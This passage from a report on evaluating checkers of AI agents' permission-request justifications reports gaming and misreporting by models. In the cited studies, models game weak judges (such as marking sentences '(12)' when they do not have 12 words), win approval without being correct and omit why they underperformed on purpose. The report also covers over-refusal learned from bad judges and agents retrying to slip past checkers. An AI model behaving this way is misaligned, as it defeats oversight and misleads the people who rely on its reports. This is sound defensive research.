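The labels should come from people who have not seen the checker's decisions. The people labelling whether a request deserves approval should use the records and the organisation's policy without reading the justification, because a convincing text could sway them as easily as a reviewer. A separate group can label the justifications.

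Cohen's kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people label 100 justifications as substantive or not. They agree on 80, and each calls 55 of the 100 substantive. If they had labelled at random in those proportions, they would agree on 50.5% of the items (0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45). Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.505) ÷ (1 − 0.505), or about 0.60.

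Plain agreement is misleading when one label is rare. If two people each marked a random 1% of a log as unjustified, they would agree on about 98% of the items, but kappa would be 0.

Models cannot yet safely replace human annotators here. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), several models judged whether extracted passages were sufficient to explain the outcome of a human rights case. In the better set-ups, their agreement with a legal expert (kappa) was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, and the sample of 30 documents was too small to measure it reliably.

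Agreement between models and people also depends on whether the models can reason before answering. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had three models and 19 students judge whether answers to maths problems were correct. Kappa between models and students was 0.07 when the models answered at once and 0.48 when they could reason first.

### New wording and new tasks

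A checker may have memorised the phrases of known templates. To test for this, the tester can reword the generic text (A) in many ways, from replacing single words to restructuring it and adding irrelevant details. Rewording doesn't change the correct label, so the checker should flag the new versions about as often as the original. The tester should also reword B and E, since a checker that approves one wording of B and rejects another is responding to style.

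All versions of one text must go either in the examples used to develop the checker or in those used to test it. If they are split between the two, the checker is in effect tested partly on text used to develop it.

The tester should also reserve whole types of task for the test. For example, the developers could build the checker using database and coding requests, and the test could use requests to send email or change cloud settings. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a model judge that its developers tuned on ten cases until it fit those cases instead of human judgment in general.

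### Existing benchmarks

No published benchmark seems to measure the quality of justifications for permission requests. The tests by Siu et al. and Yang et al. score actions, and *DelegationBench* scores whether agents ask at the right time.

The closest labelling rule comes from *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), which scores the reasons that model judges give for preferring one answer to another. A reason passes if the judge names a specific, substantive fault in the rejected answer or strength in the chosen one. It fails if the judge only calls an answer "more accurate" or mentions only surface features such as formatting. An organisation could adapt this rule by checking whether an agent's justification includes a fact about the case that is relevant to the requested access. But the benchmark applies its rule only where the judge chose the right answer, so it doesn't cover good-sounding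 reasons for bad decisions, such as C.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, split human experts' reasons into separate points and calculate the share that a model's own reasons match. Each of the model's reasons can match only one point, so a single broad statement can't count as matching several. The best of 19 models matched only about 40% of the points.

For the nightly job, an engineer might list four facts that matter: the orders are stuck, the job won't start, the agent can only read, and no other program relies on the mark. B states three of them, so it would score 0.75, while A would score 0. This measure would take more work than a yes/no label because someone has to list the facts for every case.

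### What the justification adds

A reviewer might reach the right decision from the command and records alone. To find out what the justification contributes, the tester should run the same reviewer on the same requests in four versions:

1. With no justification.
2. With the agent's own justification.
3. With the generic text (A).
4. With a justification from a different request for similar access.

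The last two versions show whether any benefit comes from the content or just from having text in the field. Everything else must stay the same, unlike in Anthropic's comparison of reviewer inputs, which changed two things at once. Joos and Pradel never tested AgentBouncer without the agent's rationale, so the rationale's contribution is unknown.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, ran a similar experiment with 14 models that judged answers to questions about images, such as charts and medical scans. They kept each answer fixed and changed only the explanation. The averages were:

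| | No explanation | Plain justification |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% |
| Correct answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% |

The justifications made the judges more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points, so a tester who looked only at accuracy would have missed the change.

Signal detection theory separates a judge's ability to tell right from wrong (d′) from its general reluctance to accept (c):

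d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of correct answers rejected)

c = ½ × [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of correct answers rejected)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. With the averages in the table, d′ rises only from 0.54 to 0.61, while c falls from −0.46 to −0.84. Cai and colleagues calculated these values for each judge separately and also found a clear average shift towards acceptance, with no clear change in the ability to discriminate.

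Generic explanations made the judges slightly less willing to accept an answer, and explanations taken from other questions made them much less willing. This is encouraging for catching A but not C. The effect also varied between models. GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when it saw a plain justification (38.5%, up from 28.1%), so an organisation has to test the reviewer it uses.

Most requests in a real log are acceptable, so a reviewer that approves everything can look accurate. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by sorting answers into four groups, based on whether the answer is correct and whether the rater judged it correctly without the justification. They measure the rater's accuracy with the justification in each group and average the four results equally. Guessing scores 0.5. For permission requests, the groups would depend on whether the request deserves approval and whether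 the reviewer decided correctly without the justification.

In their study, the justifications did not help the students, who were right 83.6% of the time without them and 80.9% with them. Rewriting the justifications in a simpler or more structured style had mixed effects on model raters' scores. For factual questions, adding notes from a separate fact-checking model raised the scores in all six comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.09.

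### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose agents submit 10,000 requests, of which 100 are unjustified. A checker catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unjustified | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Justified | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags are right, or about 15%. Justified requests outnumber unjustified ones 99 to 1, so even a 5% false-positive rate produces most of the flags. On a test set divided equally between justified and unjustified requests, about 95% of the same checker's flags would be right. An organisation therefore can't expect the proportion of correct flags in its test set to hold in use. For half the flags in the example to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9%.

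Computer security has had this problem for decades. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, restates Stefan Axelsson's argument from 2000 that a useful intrusion detector needs a very low false-alarm rate. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) reports that, because of the same problem, a detector for malicious commands produced far more false alarms than its developers expected. The paper recommends tolerating false alarms and having analysts sort through them, because a stricter detector would miss more attacks.

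Blocking every flagged request would stop 5.5 justified requests for each unjustified one. That is worthwhile only if approving an unjustified request does, on average, more than 5.5 times as much harm as stopping a justified one. Requests to delete customers' orders probably meet that condition, but requests to install a package in a test environment probably don't.

Asking the agent for more detail saves effort, but each new attempt gives the agent another chance to get past the checker. If the checker misses an unjustified request 10% of the time and its errors are independent, an agent that tries five times has a 41% chance of getting through. A vague request for detail may also lead the agent to replace an empty justification with a false one. The checker should ask for a specific fact it can look up, such as how many orders are stuck, and limit the number of attempts.

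Flags are most useful for choosing which requests to audit. An auditor who examines all 585 flagged requests finds 90 unjustified ones, while a random sample of 585 would contain about six. The auditor should also look at some unflagged requests, but only 10 of those 9,415 are unjustified, so a sample of 500 would most likely contain none of the 10. A better way to measure what the checker misses is to plant requests that the organisation knows are unjustified.

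### What agents learn from the score

Training an agent on a checker's score rewards whatever raises the score, including text that only sounds convincing. Selection can have the same effect without training, for example if an organisation tries several prompts and keeps the one that wins the most approvals.

Some of the early research was fairly hopeful. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, studied grade-school maths at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, its accuracy rose, but people with 45 seconds per solution found its work harder to check. The researchers then alternated two kinds of training:

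1. They trained a small model, the verifier, to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. They trained a larger model to play two roles. In the "helpful" role it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that did so.

Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people judged the helpful solutions more accurately. They became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The helpful model was less accurate than the one trained only for correct answers.

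In another version of the experiment, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the model only for convincing the verifier, and they continued each round until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct. They could prevent this in their main experiment because they knew the right answer to every problem. An agent rewarded only for approvals would have a similar incentive, but few permission requests have a known right answer.

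Later results show that approval can rise without any gain in correctness. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained small Qwen3 models on maths problems, using the models' judgments of their own answers as the training signal. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Zhou had kept accuracy low by preventing the models from reasoning at length. When they could do so, they made fewer errors and the gap between acceptance and correctness was much smaller.

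A panel of three judge models from different families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three had to agree. Having the judge commit to its own answer before assessing the one it was shown worked much better, reducing acceptance of wrong answers from 72% to 1%. When Zhou instead rewarded correct answers, the judge's pass rate did not become inflated. A permission reviewer could also commit to an answer first, by working out from the task and records what access the agent needs before reading the justification.

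Rewarding only correct decisions can also make the stated reasons worse. Wang and colleagues trained models to choose the better of two answers and explain why. When they rewarded only the choice, the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. When they rewarded only the reasons, the choices stopped matching the reasons. Multiplying the two rewards, so that a model needed both a correct choice and good reasons, reduced one-sided praise to 0.05% and made the choices more accurate.

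A checker can also discourage requests that agents should make. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer questions or say "I don't know". One judge wrongly rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The model trained on its verdicts then refused 98% of new questions of that type, though it got 94% right when the researchers blocked "I don't know". The model's overall accuracy and refusal rate did not reveal the problem.

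If a checker keeps rejecting the standard recovery text (E), agents might learn to leave crashed jobs alone or look for a way around the limits. The organisation should therefore measure errors separately for each type of request.

Penalising what a model reveals in its visible reasoning can also teach it to conceal a fault without removing it.

### Training models to confess

One possible answer is to reward honesty separately from success. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that follows its main answer with a "confession" listing the instructions it should have followed, whether it followed them, and any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and the confession does not affect the reward for the main answer.

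In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This figure is apparently a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unconfessed would be higher. Most of these failures came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed.

OpenAI also tested training with a weak judge. The model had to write sentences with exact word counts, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words, and the judge increasingly accepted them. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but those became more honest during training, until the model admitted nearly all its violations.

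*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that admitting a trick is usually easier than inventing a convincing denial. Even if a false denial fools the judge half the time, confessing gets more reward on average as long as the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time. The argument is weaker when a model says it did nothing wrong, because checking that claim can be as hard as checking the original work. A model also has less reason to confess if it can predict which denials will succeed.

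In their January 2026 follow-up, training improved confessions on most tests but seemed to make them worse on one about deliberate underperformance. In most of those failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid a consequence of scoring well. This matters for D because an agent could likewise admit that it asked for write access before checking the orders and still not mention the old script's comment. On tests of whether a hint had influenced an answer, monitors that read confessions also often did worse than monitors that read the model's reasoning.

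*Split Personality Training* (2026) raises a different concern, that training a model to confess could in theory make its ordinary work worse, because the training changes the same weights the model uses for that work. The paper's method instead trains honest reporting into a small add-on that is switched off while the model does its main task.

After each permission request, an organisation could ask the agent for a confession stating whether it had considered narrower access and whether it had read any instruction to make the request. The organisation should keep the answers out of any reward for getting requests approved, or the confession would become a second justification. Confessions only cover what has already happened, so they suit audits better than approvals.

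### Scoring text, verified claims or outcomes

A checker can score the text of a justification, the truth of its claims or the results of granting the access:

| What the score measures | How an agent can raise it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the text | Write more convincingly | False claims, as in C |
| Verified claims | State more true and relevant facts | Unfavourable facts the agent leaves out; the real reason in D |
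| Later outcomes | Do the work successfully with the access it requested | Unnecessary access that happened to do no harm |

Scoring the text of a justification takes the fewest resources but seems the worst choice for training, because an agent can improve its score without changing what it requests. A checker that verifies the agent's claims is harder to exploit, especially if it also looks up facts the agent didn't mention.

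Outcomes are the most direct measure of what the organisation cares about, but they are known only after the decision. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that reveals some of them earlier. It runs a command, records what the command did and keeps the result only if a model approves. The model also looks for effects that the command sets up for later, and is instructed that the absence of a visible effect doesn't prove safety.

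If the organisation learned only from requests it had granted, it would never discover which refusals were mistakes, because refused requests have no outcome. To find out, it could run the tasks behind a sample of refused requests on a copy of the system, both with the requested access and with less.

Wang and colleagues' combined reward suggests a score for training agents:

score = (1 if the task needed this access, otherwise 0) × share of the relevant facts stated correctly

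B would score 1 × 0.75 when the agent asks only to reset the marks, and 0 when it asks for write access to every table. C would score 0 if the agent wanted to delete the orders, however well it wrote its justification. D could still score as highly as B, because the formula doesn't measure motive.

Any score can have weaknesses that agents learn to exploit, so the organisation also needs an audit that plays no part in training. Zhou found the gap between approval and correctness by checking the models' answers against solutions that the judge never saw. The organisation could have people investigate a random sample of requests each month and compare the share that deserved approval with the share the checker approved. If the checker's approval rate rises while the audited share stays the same, the agents have probably learned to write what the checker approves.
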